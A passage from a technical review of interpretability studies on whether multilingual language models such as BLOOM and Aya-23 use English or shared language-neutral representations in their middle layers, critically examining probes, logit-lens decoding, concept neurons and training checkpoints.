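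The classifier result does not rule out language-neutral middle layers either, because a model that has to answer in Hindi must represent that somewhere, and a good classifier would find it. Holmström and colleagues also measured how much languages mix in the full space, using each token's five nearest neighbours. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when many tokens have neighbours from at least three other languages. BLOOM-7.1B scored 0.40, against 0.15 for OPT-6.7B, a model trained mostly on English, and 0.70 for SmolLM3-3B, a recent multilingual model. This is better evidence that BLOOM's middle layers are partly shared, though it does not show which language, if any, they are closest to.

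The Gaussian probe can also understate how much languages mix. XGLM, the 30-language model, scored 0.44 on the neighbour measure, slightly above BLOOM-7.1B, but its share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own was only 0.03. Its variance is spread over more than a thousand directions, where the clouds stay apart even though neighbouring tokens come from many languages.

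### Hindi and the limits of the sample

Training share cannot explain Hindi's lead, because Hindi is not among the four languages that make up 70 per cent of BLOOM's corpus. Hindi also leads in mGPT, where its score reaches 0.20 at layer 3. Shani and Basirat know of no linguistic or computational reason for Hindi's lead. They suggest that the Hindi full stop, the danda, might affect how the models represent punctuation, or that tokenizers might split Hindi into unusually many pieces.

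Neither suggestion goes very far. Averaging the pieces of a word gives each word one vector however many tokens it has, so splitting can't simply give Hindi more votes, although it may change how the vectors scatter. Punctuation explains only some of the words involved. Shani and Basirat compared the probability of a word under its own language S with its probability under another language T:

Λ = P(S | h) / P(T | h)

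A value below 1 means that the foreign cloud fits better. Among words with Λ below 0.1, punctuation and proper names are the most common. For English and French, the one pair they inspected by hand, the nouns were mostly cognates such as "decade" or loans such as "club". They conclude that such words end up in a foreign cloud because the two languages share the form, without any translation. But BLOOM's list of words with Λ between 0.2 and 0.3 includes English "steel", "tumour" and "contraceptives", for which the Hindi cloud was more than three times as probable as the English one. These words look nothing like their Hindi equivalents.

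A likelier explanation is that the Hindi cloud is wider than the others. When several clouds share a centre, words far from it are assigned to the widest cloud, whatever their language. This would also explain why Hindi leads in two models with such different training mixes. Shani and Basirat do not report the widths of the clouds, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test by giving all nine clouds the same spread.

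The sample is also small. At about 20 words a sentence, 100 sentences give some 2,000 words per language. That is plenty for fitting a cloud in two dimensions, but the covariance of a cloud in 100 dimensions has more than 5,000 numbers. Shani and Basirat also scored the same words they had used to fit the clouds. If the outer layers keep many directions, each cloud will fit its own words too closely, and the languages will look more separate there than they are. Shani and Basirat say they used so few sentences because of limited computing power, and they call for tests on larger models.

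The overlap depends on model size. In BLOOM-560M, the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own peaked at 0.21, and Holmström and colleagues place the change to heavy overlap somewhere between 560 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion model is above that threshold, and the 7.1-billion model behaves similarly. None of these tests included the full 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

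The task also differs from the one in the Llama-2 experiment. Wendler and colleagues read the hidden state just before the model produced the Chinese translation of a French word. Shani and Basirat read the hidden states at every word of an ordinary sentence, where the model only has to continue in the same language. A model could need a pivot language to translate but not to continue a sentence.

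### Decoding BLOOM anyway

A few researchers have used the logit lens on BLOOM despite its problems. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) put factual questions, such as the capital of Canada, to BLOOM-560M in seven languages and to Llama-2-7B in twelve. At each layer they ran a language identifier on the ten tokens the lens ranked highest. English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama-2. In BLOOM the tokens were a mix of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in Latin script, and the mix was similar whatever the language of the question.

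This could be a sign of a space that belongs to no single language, as Wang and colleagues interpret it. But German is not one of BLOOM's training languages, so its presence suggests that the language identifier was mislabeling word fragments. They also call BLOOM's latent space less interpretable than Llama-2's and took their individual examples from Llama-2 for that reason.

They also tracked how highly the lens ranked the correct answer and its English translation. In BLOOM both began to rise at around layer 15, and from layer 19 the English word fell while the answer in the target language kept rising. This is the closest thing in BLOOM to the Llama-2 pattern, but it is weak evidence for English in particular, because they tracked no third language, and French or Spanish might have risen just as far. Five of the seven languages use Latin script, and many answers are names spelled the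 same or nearly the same in all five.

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, decoded BLOOM-7.1B while it answered exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The probability of English stayed below 0.1 throughout. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the language of the prompt had a probability of 0.4 to 1 up to layer 10, faded in the middle layers and recovered after layer 20. They conclude that BLOOM has no bias towards English. But a lens that echoes the input would produce the same high early values, and readings were unstable in the middle layers, where a pivot language would appear. BLOOM got only 16 per cent of these questions right, so there was little successful reasoning to observe in any language.

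Both groups also measured cosine similarity. Tamo and colleagues found that the hidden states for the same prompt in English and in another language had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 in BLOOM-7.1B's middle layers, and they infer that the space is strongly language-invariant. But randomly chosen pairs of hidden states in that model average about 0.95, so most of the similarity comes from the hidden states lying in a narrow cone.

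Wang and colleagues addressed this by measuring similarity across languages for the same fact, for two facts of the same type (the capitals of Canada and Spain) and for two unrelated facts. In BLOOM-560M, the unrelated pairs became less similar at around layer 9 and the pairs of the same type at around layer 15, while the same fact in two languages stayed close until layer 19. The cone would raise all three similarities alike, so the gaps between them reflect content that the languages share. Like the earlier comparison of translated with randomly paired sentences in BLOOM, this supports a common space in the middle layers, but it does not settle whether English lies nearer to that space than other languages do. Bayazit and colleagues later compared a Gaussian probe of the same kind with both lenses on newer models that the lenses can read.

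## BLOOM during training: Spanish concept neurons that come to produce English

BigScience published checkpoints of BLOOM, copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining, which let researchers see how the shared middle layers formed. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) used them to follow single concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", through training. When they switched on neurons that respond to a concept in Spanish text, BLOOM wrote mainly Spanish at an early checkpoint but mostly English at a later one.

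This looks like an English pivot developing in a model whose corpus is only 30 per cent English. It also seems to contradict Shani and Basirat, whose dominance scores showed no special role for English in BLOOM's middle layers. The way the experiment gets the model to write explains most of the contradiction.

Riemenschneider and Frank did most of their work on BLOOM-560M and repeated the main measurements on BLOOM-7.1B. BLOOM's public checkpoints are far apart in training, so they also trained their own 257-million-parameter model and saved it much more often. They drew its training text evenly from 16 languages, so English makes up about 6 per cent.

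### Finding the neurons for a concept

Every layer of the model has a feed-forward block, which computes part of the correction that the layer adds to the hidden state. The block consists of several thousand *neurons*, each of which outputs one number per token, its activation. BLOOM-560M has roughly 100,000 neurons in its 24 layers. An *expert neuron* for a concept has a high activation in sentences that contain the concept and a low one in other sentences. Riemenschneider and Frank found them in five steps:

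1. Sample 200 concepts from WordNet, a database that lists the separate meanings of English words. The sample includes "earthquake" and "joy" but also "Wednesday", "percent" and "someone".
2. For each concept, collect 100 to 1,000 English Wikipedia sentences that contain it and 1,000 that do not, and machine-translate them all into the model's other languages.
3. Run the sentences of one language through the model and record each neuron's highest activation in each sentence.
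4. Score every neuron by how well its activation separates the two groups of sentences.
5. Keep the 500 neurons with the highest scores.

The score in the fourth step is average precision. To compute it, sort the sentences from the highest activation to the lowest. At each sentence that contains the concept, work out what fraction of the sentences up to that point contain it, then average those fractions. Suppose that two of five sentences are about earthquakes and that a neuron ranks them first and third (invented numbers):

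AP = (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83

A neuron that put both earthquake sentences on top would score 1.

Each language has its own list of 500 neurons for a concept. The overlap between two languages is the fraction of the list that they share:

O = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / 500

### How much the languages share

Late in training, two languages share on average about 83 of the 500 expert neurons identified for each. Riemenschneider and Frank call this remarkable for a model with more than 200 million feed-forward parameters. The number of neurons is a fairer comparison, but the overlap is still large by that standard, since two random sets of 500 from 100,000 neurons would share only two or three.

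They also compared languages layer by layer. The first layers contain many expert neurons, but languages share few of them, probably because these neurons respond to particular word pieces. The overlap is highest in layers 10 to 17, where it stays below 0.4 on their chart, and falls again towards the end, where the model has to choose a word in a specific language. The comparison seems to use the top 500 neurons in each layer, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.1.

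The translated sentences probably inflate the overlap. The earthquake sentences in each language are translations of the same English ones, so they mention the same places, dates and magnitudes. A neuron that responds to "Japan" could therefore count as an earthquake expert in every language. But the sentences are the same at every checkpoint, so this can't explain why the overlap grows during training.

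Most of that growth comes early. Riemenschneider and Frank correlated the scores of all the neurons, not just the top 500, between pairs of languages. The correlations were weak at step 1,000, much stronger by step 100,000, and hardly changed after that. Languages in the Latin script correlated more strongly with one another than with languages in other scripts. The four Dravidian languages in the test, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, also correlated strongly with one another although each has its own script, so shared word pieces can't fully explain the correlations.

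The 257-million-parameter model followed a similar course. It first separated the Cyrillic languages from the Latin ones, and by step 512 the language families had begun to form their own groups. Its Germanic and Romance languages matched each other better than either group matched Swahili, Shona, Xhosa and Zulu. This is evidence on the role of training share, because languages came to share concept neurons in a model trained on no more English text than Zulu.

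As the sharing grew, it became harder to tell which language a hidden state came from. Riemenschneider and Frank took one random token from each of 100 sentences per language and trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify the language. At step 1,000, accuracy was high in every layer. At step 400,000, it was 57 per cent in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered to its earlier level. They suggest that the middle layers become more language-agnostic while the last layers keep the information needed to choose the next word.

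Holmström and colleagues, by contrast, could identify a sentence's language almost perfectly from the middle layers of BLOOM-7.1B. They had only ten languages to tell apart, while Riemenschneider and Frank classified single tokens, which may be commas or names, and had only 80 training tokens per language. Both results make sense if the middle layers still represent the language, but in a form that a classifier trained on little data has trouble detecting.

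### What the model writes with no prompt

To test whether expert neurons affect the model's output, Riemenschneider and Frank fixed the 500 neurons for a concept at their median activations. For "earthquake" in Spanish, they took the medians over the Spanish earthquake sentences. They then gave BLOOM-560M only a start token, which indicates no topic or language, and let it write up to 64 tokens. They generated 100 texts for each of the 200 concepts, or 20,000 per checkpoint, and used software to identify the language of each text.

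At step 10,000 the Spanish earthquake neurons produced somewhat garbled Spanish about volcanoes and intensity, but at step 400,000 they produced English such as "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday."

Riemenschneider and Frank show each language's share in bar charts. The table below lists the three most frequent languages, in order, for each language whose neurons they fixed. A dash means they did not chart that step.

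| Training step | Spanish neurons | Chinese neurons | Swahili neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Spanish, English, Portuguese | Chinese, English, Spanish | English, Spanish, Portuguese |
| 100,000 | English, Chinese, Spanish | – | English, Spanish, Portuguese |
| 200,000 | English, Spanish, French | – | English, Spanish, French |
| 300,000 | Chinese, English, French | – | English, French, Chinese |
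| 400,000 | English, Spanish, French | English, Spanish, French | English, Spanish, Portuguese |

The charts' scale is marked only up to 50 per cent, so "mostly English" probably means about half of the texts. The Swahili neurons did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint. Riemenschneider and Frank take this as a sign that BLOOM had too little Swahili text throughout training.

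The language labels are imperfect. Korean is among the ten most frequent languages at almost every step from 10,000 on, although BLOOM was not trained on Korean. If some of those texts were really Chinese, the charts understate Chinese. Riemenschneider and Frank also did not measure how often the texts were about the right concept, and some of their examples are only loosely related to it. One of the "earthquake" texts from Chinese neurons at step 400,000 reports that there is no obvious risk to a city, and a "joy" text reads like a product review.

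The early result depends on the step-10,000 checkpoint, whose released file may be mislabelled. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) report in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* that the released BLOOM-560M files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 are duplicates, and they discarded both. Riemenschneider and Frank discarded two checkpoints that appeared to be corrupted, but kept the one for step 10,000. They were probably right to keep it, because it behaves like an early model. Its language classifier does well in all layers, as at step 1,000, and its output follows the language of the neurons, which is not true of any later checkpoint. The file for step 500,000 is more likely to be the mislabelled copy.

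### Why the English text need not come from an English middle

*NEW PUBLICATION* (2025), Heidelberg University's short announcement of the research, stresses that the later checkpoint writes English "without any prompting to switch languages". But the model wasn't prompted to write Spanish either. Given only a start token, a language model tends to write in a language in which many of its training texts began. For BLOOM that is likely to be English, whatever its middle layers look like.

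The effect of the neurons on the output language can be separated from this default:

P(ℓ | fixed neurons) ∝ P(ℓ) × w(ℓ)

Here P(ℓ) is the probability that the untouched model starts a text in language ℓ, and w(ℓ) is how strongly the fixed neurons favour that language. Suppose that half of the texts are English when the neurons are fixed. The neurons favour English if the untouched model writes it only a quarter of the time, but not if it already writes it half the time. Riemenschneider and Frank report no run with the neurons left alone, so their charts show only the combined effect of P(ℓ) and w(ℓ).

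The Swahili neurons, the closest to a control, produced English most often at step 10,000, while the Spanish neurons most often produced Spanish and the Chinese neurons Chinese. The Spanish and Chinese neurons must therefore have carried information about their own languages. By step 400,000, the language the neurons came from made little difference. English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Chinese were the five most frequent languages for all three sets, in the same order except that French and Portuguese swapped places for the Swahili neurons. Spanish ranked second even for the Chinese neurons, so its second place for the Spanish neurons doesn't show that they were still linked to Spanish.

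This supports Riemenschneider and Frank's main claim that the concept neurons stop being tied to one language during training. It does not show that the neurons become specific to English. Something else in the model seems to determine the output language once the neurons no longer do.

Other work makes it plausible that a separate part of the model chooses the output language. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that are active for only one language and found them mainly in the first and last few layers. Setting those neurons to fixed values changed the probability that the model wrote in that language. Riemenschneider and Frank instead chose neurons by concept. Once those neurons no longer distinguished languages, fixing their values would not have changed the model's default language.

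The checkpoint at step 300,000 is also evidence against the idea that the shared neurons hold concepts in an English form. If they did, fixing Spanish neurons should have produced English most often. The most frequent output language was instead Chinese, although the degree of sharing between languages had barely changed since step 100,000. The result for Swahili neurons complicates this interpretation, because fixing them at the same step did produce English most often. The choice of neurons therefore had some effect on the output language, but did not shift it towards the language the neurons came from.

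A Spanish prompt would be a better test. If a researcher fixed the activations of the earthquake neurons and the model continued in Spanish about earthquakes, the neurons would be supplying the concept and the prompt the language. If English words kept appearing, there would be stronger evidence that the model leans towards English. Riemenschneider and Frank leave open whether the model can reliably use its shared neurons when writing in a particular language, especially one with little training text.

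### Other studies of the checkpoints

Wang, Minervini and Ponti studied grammar instead of concepts. For features such as number (singular or plural) and gender, they found the 50 entries of the hidden state that best predicted the feature in each language, then counted how many of these entries each pair of languages shared. In the fully trained BLOOM-560M, the overlap for number and gender peaked at layers 13 and 17, in the region where concept neurons also overlap most.

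The overlap rose steadily during training in BLOOM-1.7B, but fell almost to nothing in BLOOM-560M at step 600,000 and in BLOOM-1.1B at step 400,000. It later recovered in BLOOM-1.1B. Wang, Minervini and Ponti suggest that small models may pass through bad regions during training, but say an error in saving the checkpoints could also be responsible. The same checkpoints also did badly in English, and their accuracy in other languages was close to guessing. Because the whole model was failing at those points, the drops are weak evidence about how languages come to share neurons.

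They also report that overlap correlates with cross-lingual transfer, meaning how well a model fine-tuned on an English task does the same task in other languages. Averaged over languages, the correlation on a sentence-understanding task was about 0.8 for the two smaller models. The failed checkpoints, which score badly on both measures, probably explain part of that correlation. In BLOOM-1.7B, which had no such drop in scores, the correlation was 0.40 and not statistically significant, but it was calculated from only four checkpoints.

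Their smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training. Riemenschneider and Frank propose that limited capacity forces a model to compress several languages into shared neurons, which would fit this result. But chance alone would make the overlap twice as high in the smaller model, because 50 entries are about 5 per cent of a hidden state with 1,024 entries and 2.4 per cent of one with 2,048.

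Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed a BLOOM model with about a billion parameters, comparing checkpoints at 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens. The first is about as early as step 10,000 in BLOOM-560M. They trained a *crosscoder*, a small network that describes the middle-layer hidden states of all three checkpoints with one common list of 16,384 features. They then estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the correct verb form for a subject. The share of a feature's effect that falls at one checkpoint c is:

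share(c) = |effect at c| / the sum of |effect| over the three checkpoints

A feature that detects the main verb only in English had shares of 0.78, 0.14 and 0.07 across the three checkpoints, so it mattered mostly at the earliest. A feature for proper nouns in six languages had shares of 0.05, 0.31 and 0.64. A feature for relative pronouns in five languages was about equally important at all three.

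The crosscoder computes a single activation for each feature from all three checkpoints together. It can therefore show BLOOM relying less on an English-only feature and more on a multilingual one, but it can't show an English-only feature becoming multilingual.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut also counted how many of the ten most important features two languages had in common. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the number fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared far fewer features, and most of those Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation and brackets. In the geometry probe, however, Hindi's region received more words from other languages than any other region did. If Hindi were a meeting point for meaning, it should share more than punctuation features, so the low sharing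 fits the guess that Hindi's region was simply wider than the others.

### Fitting the two BLOOM results together

Shani and Basirat measured where hidden states lie while BLOOM processes sentences in a known language, whereas Riemenschneider and Frank measured which language it generates when the output language is unconstrained. A model can start most of its texts in English even if its middle layers favour no language. Both groups found a shared region in the middle of a 24-layer model, at layers 5 to 18 for the hidden states and 10 to 17 for the concept neurons.

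However, Riemenschneider and Frank ran the generation test only on BLOOM-560M, while Shani and Basirat studied the geometry of BLOOM-1.7B. Holmström and colleagues found that languages overlap heavily in activation space only above about 560 million parameters. The English output therefore comes from a model whose languages are less mixed than those of BLOOM-1.7B, and none of these studies ran the generation test on the larger model.

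Together, the two results make a strong English pivot in BLOOM unlikely, but neither rules out a slight lean towards English in the shared layers. The geometry probe probably kept only two directions of the hidden state, and the generation test has no run without fixed neurons to compare with. Languages in the Latin script share more neurons and features with one another than with Hindi or Arabic, which suggests that the middle layers are only partly language-neutral.

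The 257-million-parameter model would be a good place to test whether Spanish neurons come to produce English because English has more training text, since its 16 languages had equal amounts. If its Spanish neurons came to produce English anyway, English's share of the training text could not be the reason. Riemenschneider and Frank measured shared neurons in that model but did not report a generation test on it. Apertus also has published checkpoints, but more than half of its training text is English, so the same test on Apertus could not rule out that explanation.

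## Aya-23: the words decoded from its middle layers

The logit lens finds real words in Aya-23's middle layers, whereas it gave mostly meaningless tokens in BLOOM's. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23 to translate Spanish words into a range of languages. For an average of 85 per cent of the words, the lens decoded a correct translation from some layer before the last, though often in a language other than the one requested.

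Comparisons suggest that English appears less often among these decoded words in Aya-23 than in models trained mostly on English. Aya-23's pretraining mix is unpublished, so the difference could come from English's share of the training text, the vocabulary, the instruction tuning or a better command of the other languages.

### Word translation in 13 languages

Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, tested whether a balanced model uses several languages at once while an English-centred model uses a single pivot language. They compared Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, whose training tokens were about 8 per cent multilingual, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model with 20,000 extra vocabulary tokens and further training on Chinese text.

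Trinley and colleagues took their words from the dataset behind *Separating Tongue from Thought*, an activation-patching study. The dataset covers 13 languages: Chinese, Dutch, English, Estonian, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Aya-23 supports all except Estonian and Finnish. Each prompt gives five words with their translations, then a sixth word to translate. In one English-to-Chinese prompt, the sixth word is "book" and the answer is 书. Trinley and colleagues ran 54 translation tasks, about a third of the 156 possible ordered language pairs.

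At every layer, they added up the lens's probabilities for the answer and its synonyms in each of the 13 languages, including those not used in the task. They applied a threshold of 0.1 to exclude false matches, but this could also exclude a hidden state whose probability is spread thinly over many languages, which is one way a language-neutral state might look.

The paper's formula multiplies the hidden state by the output matrix without the rescaling that the model applies first. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, and a longer vector makes the softmax output more peaked. The ranking of the languages at a given layer is therefore more reliable evidence than the exact height of a curve.

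In English-to-Chinese translation, several languages had a noticeable probability in Aya-23 between layers 20 and 27. English had the highest, and Japanese also appeared although the task did not involve it. In Llama-3.1, English led in most layers, with few other languages present and Chinese appearing only at the end. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese led in most layers even though the words to be translated were English.

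English was the input language in this task, so only Japanese and the other extra languages could be pivots here.

### What the significance tests compare

To cover all 54 tasks, Trinley and colleagues reduced each language's curve to the area under it. This is roughly the sum of the language's probability p over the model's 32 layers:

A(ℓ) ≈ p_1(ℓ) + p_2(ℓ) + … + p_32(ℓ)

They then compared the areas from two models with a Mann-Whitney U test. The test takes every pair made of one task from each model and counts how often the first model has the larger area. If the models don't differ, this should happen in about half the pairs. Because they ran 39 tests across many languages and models, they divided the usual cut-off of 0.05 by 39 and counted a difference as significant only if the p-value was below 0.0013.

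By this test, they report that Aya-23 differs from Llama-3.1 in 8 of the 13 languages, but they name only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. Unless English is the unnamed eighth, the test found no difference in English, although less reliance on English was part of what they set out to show. They also write that English still has significantly higher probabilities than the other languages.

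Llama-3.1 does not officially support four of the seven languages (Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean). If a model writes poor Korean, its Korean area will be small in tasks that ask for Korean, whatever its middle layers are like. The p-values are also probably too small, because the test assumes independent observations and the 54 tasks reuse the same languages and concepts.

Trinley and colleagues used the same areas to test whether the input or the output language matters more. Using a language as the output changed its area significantly for 12 of the 13 languages, while using it as the input did so for only 7. They conclude that the output language influences the internal representations more.

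However, the area includes the last layers, where the model has to produce the output language. A language with a probability of 0.6 in the last five layers and 0 elsewhere has an area of 3, the same as a language with 0.2 in fifteen middle layers (invented numbers). The 12 of 13 may therefore show little more than that the models usually answer in the right language. The result for input languages avoids this problem, but the lens may decode the input word only because it is in the prompt. A fair comparison would add up only the middle layers.

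### English as a share of correct intermediate answers

Bafna and colleagues tested Aya-23-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They took 400 English words, split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and used Google Translate to collect translations and synonyms in 35 other languages. The models translated from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, for a total of 108 language pairs. Aya-23 supports Spanish and Hindi but not Telugu. The researchers left out the last layers when they counted languages.

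They decoded a word from each of the last ten layers and checked it against the lists for all 36 languages. The target language took over in roughly the last four layers. For the layers before those, they recorded the language of every correct answer that was not in the target language. English made up 30.7 per cent of these answers in Aya-23 and 48.5 per cent in Llama-3.1. The 15 most common languages accounted for 85 per cent of them in Aya-23 and 97 per cent in Llama-3.1, so the answers in Aya-23 were also spread over more languages.

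This is better evidence of an English pivot than the English-to-Chinese curves, because English was never the source language and was the target in only a few of the pairs. By their count, Aya-23 supports 24 languages, with Simplified and Traditional Chinese as two. An even split would give each about 4 per cent, and English leads with more than seven times that. Still, more than two-thirds of the correct answers were in other languages.

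Some of the English may come from the prompt, since the instruction was always in English ("Translate the following word from Spanish to Marathi"). Bafna and colleagues note that a different prompt language might have an effect.

Their way of decoding longer words probably favours English as well. When a word takes several tokens, they feed the model the first token that its last layer chose, then apply the lens again to get the second. A middle layer therefore has to continue a word that the last layer began in the target language. In one translation from Hindi to Turkish, for example, the lens decoded the Korean word for "animal" with the Turkish plural ending "lar" attached. Common English words usually fit in one token, so this problem rarely affects them.

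Bafna and colleagues wanted to know why models write poorly in languages with little training text. Their hypothesis is that a model often finds the right concept but then fails to put it into the target language. They measured how many of the failures were of this kind:

TLP = (C_mid − C_final) / (N − C_final)

Here N is the number of words, C_mid is the number with a correct answer in some language at some layer before the last, and C_final is the number the model translated correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 320 of 400 words had a correct answer before the last layer and 200 had a correct final translation. Then in 120 of the 200 failures, or 60 per cent, the model had reached the right concept but failed to translate it.

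For Aya-23 this share averaged 72 per cent with Spanish as the source, 60 per cent with Hindi and 18 per cent with Telugu. The Telugu figure is low because Aya-23 often failed to understand the Telugu word. It had a correct answer at an earlier layer for only 25 per cent of Telugu words.

These shares are somewhat inflated, because a middle layer counts as correct if it gives the right word in any of 35 languages, whereas the last layer must give it in the target language. Still, of the final answers that Aya-23 got right, 92.6 per cent had appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the target. This supports the view that the model settles on a concept before it chooses the target word, at least for single words. The study did not measure this for longer tasks.

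### English in ordinary sentences

When a model writes a sentence, it has many possible next words, and many of them carry grammar instead of content. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied sentence generation in four larger models, including Aya-23-35B, in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. Each model generated 720 sentences from open-ended prompts such as the French "Il a vu un" ("He saw a"), with ten prompts for each of 72 target words.

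For each word a model wrote, they collected the English words that the lens decoded at that position across the layers. GPT-4o then picked the closest one and graded its similarity to the model's word from 1 to 5. They counted a word as having passed through English if the grade was 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation). They checked 100 of the grades by hand.

Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison because no Chinese word is spelled like an English one. The table shows the share of Mandarin words that passed through English and how many of the test words each model has as a single token.

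| Model | Languages listed for training | Mandarin words through English | Test words with a single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% | 50 of 64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | none of 64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% | 35 of 64 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% | 47 of 64 |

The last column is relevant to Wendler and colleagues' suspicion that models rely less on English when a language has whole-word tokens of its own. Gemma has slightly more single-token Mandarin words than Aya-23 but routes far more of its Mandarin through English, so vocabulary alone can't explain the gap between them. Model size alone can't explain how much English the models use either. Schut and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause because the larger Llama used less English than Gemma or Mixtral, but Aya-23-35B has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B and used English least.

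That leaves the training languages as the most likely cause, but it is unclear which feature of them matters. Aya-23 is the only one of the four with Mandarin among its listed languages, so it may use less English there because it handles Mandarin better. Llama's results are evidence against this. Dutch and Mandarin are not among its listed languages, yet it sent a smaller share of their words through English (51 and 55 per cent) than of French and German words (57 and 58 per cent).

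Aya-23's advantage over Llama was probably small outside Mandarin. Trinley and colleagues put Aya-23's average over Dutch, French, German and Mandarin at about 50 per cent, against about 70 per cent for Gemma. If 50 per cent is accurate, Aya-23 averaged about 53 per cent in the three European languages, compared with 55 per cent for Llama.

Shared spelling inflates the figures for European languages in every model. Dutch "water" is also an English word, so when the lens decodes it, its language is ambiguous. Schut and colleagues mark such words in their charts. But in their overview of the test words, they count no overlap between German and English, although "Bank", "Bus" and "Taxi" differ from the English words only in the capital letter. If they applied the same rule to the generated sentences, the German figures are too high.

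The grading was also lenient. One of the worked examples they gave GPT-4o lists 11 decoded items for the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"), and the sample answer picks "how" as a close synonym. They don't report how often a list decoded from a different word would contain a match by chance. They also looked only for English, so their figures can't show whether French or Spanish words came up just as often.

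The lens often decoded nouns and verbs in English before decoding them in the output language. It rarely did this for adpositions (words such as "in" and "to"), determiners or conjunctions in Aya-23 and Llama-3.1. When Llama generated a French sentence about a boat, for example, the lens decoded "water", "lake" and "sun" before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it decoded no English words for "du" or "le".

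An overall figure like 41 per cent can therefore combine two very different rates. For example, if half the words in a text are nouns and verbs, 70 per cent of those could pass through English but only 12 per cent of the rest (invented numbers). Experiments that ask for single nouns or verbs, like the translation tasks, probably overstate how much English there is in the middle layers when a model writes ordinary text. Part of the difference between the two rates may come from the measurement, though, because a word like the French "du" ("of the") has no exact one-word translation in English.

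### Are related languages pivots?

Trinley and colleagues conclude that Aya-23 activates typologically related languages during translation, citing Japanese in the English-to-Chinese task. "Typologically related" is an odd description of Japanese and Chinese, which belong to different language families and have very different grammars. Elsewhere, Trinley and colleagues call the pair typologically distinct but historically linked. The two languages do share many written characters.

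The Japanese result is hard to interpret because some words are written the same way in Japanese and Chinese. For example, 学生 means "student" in both Japanese and Simplified Chinese, so if the lens decodes it, the token alone can't show which language the state is closer to. Aya-23 also supports Traditional Chinese, which adds to the confusion. "Cloud" is 云 in Simplified Chinese but 雲 in both Traditional Chinese and Japanese, so a probe with only the Simplified form on its Chinese list would count 雲 as Japanese.

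The dataset limits the problem by using words whose tokens overlap little between languages. "Book", for example, is 书 in Chinese and 本 in Japanese. Trinley and colleagues call the remaining overlap between Japanese and Chinese minimal but say it could affect their analysis. They don't report how many words it involves. Using word pairs that the two languages write differently, as Zhong and colleagues did, would avoid the overlap.

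Chinese-LLaMA-2 gives another reason for doubt. Japanese also had a steady probability in this model during English-to-Chinese translation, although the model officially supports only Chinese and some English. Shared characters would explain this. So would a real closeness between Japanese and Chinese words in any model that knows Chinese well, but then the Japanese would not be a result of balanced training.

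The same study also compared neuron activity, and the results don't isolate an effect of balanced training. Trinley and colleagues gave the three models French or Chinese sentences with some words replaced by words from another language, then compared which neurons were active. The French-based texts shared slightly more neurons than the Chinese-based ones in all three models, and the difference was significant in 28 of 32 layers in Aya-23, 24 in Llama-3.1 and 31 in Chinese-LLaMA-2. They attribute this to script and language similarity, not the training mix. They also found that the neurons that best distinguish mixed from unmixed text in Aya-23 are concentrated in layers 27 to 31, which they interpret as evidence that most earlier layers are language-agnostic. But as they acknowledge, these neurons detect mixing, so their position is weak evidence of where the model represents a particular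 language.

The counts from Bafna and colleagues could have tested the idea on many more languages, but they have the same weakness with Japanese. Their lists average six Japanese translations per word and only one in each Chinese script. A valid Chinese synonym missing from the Chinese list would count as Japanese if it also exists in Japanese.

Their other examples don't look like a preference for related languages. The Vietnamese word for "slow" appeared in a middle layer during translation from Spanish to Uzbek, and the Korean word for "animal" appeared during translation between Hindi and Turkish. They don't name the model behind these examples, but Aya-23 supports both Vietnamese and Korean, while Llama-3.1 supports neither.

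The mix of intermediate languages hardly changed with the target, which is the strongest evidence against pivots through related languages. If Aya-23 passed through relatives of the output language, Italian should become more common when the target is Spanish, and Japanese when the target is Chinese. Bafna and colleagues chart the breakdown by target only for Llama-3.1, where the mix looked similar for all targets until the target language itself became dominant, but they describe the chart for Aya-23 as similar. This fits a shared representation in the middle layers that is closest to English and fairly close to several other well-supported languages.

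## Aya-23: what happens when its hidden states are changed

When the logit lens decodes "book" from a middle layer of Aya-23 during a translation into Chinese, the hidden state at that layer points towards the English word, but the later layers may not use this part of the state. The English word could be a by-product, just as a hidden state about books may also point a little towards "library". The evidence from decoded words is therefore correlational, including the finding that a smaller share of Mandarin passes through English in Aya-23 than in Gemma.

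To find out what a hidden state does, researchers change it partway through a run and look at the effect on the output. They can replace it with a state from another run (activation patching), add a vector to it (steering) or mix two states in varying proportions (interpolation). Researchers have tried all three on Aya-23. The results suggest that its languages share representations of concepts, and some suggest that these representations are biased towards English.

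### Copying the language and the concept separately

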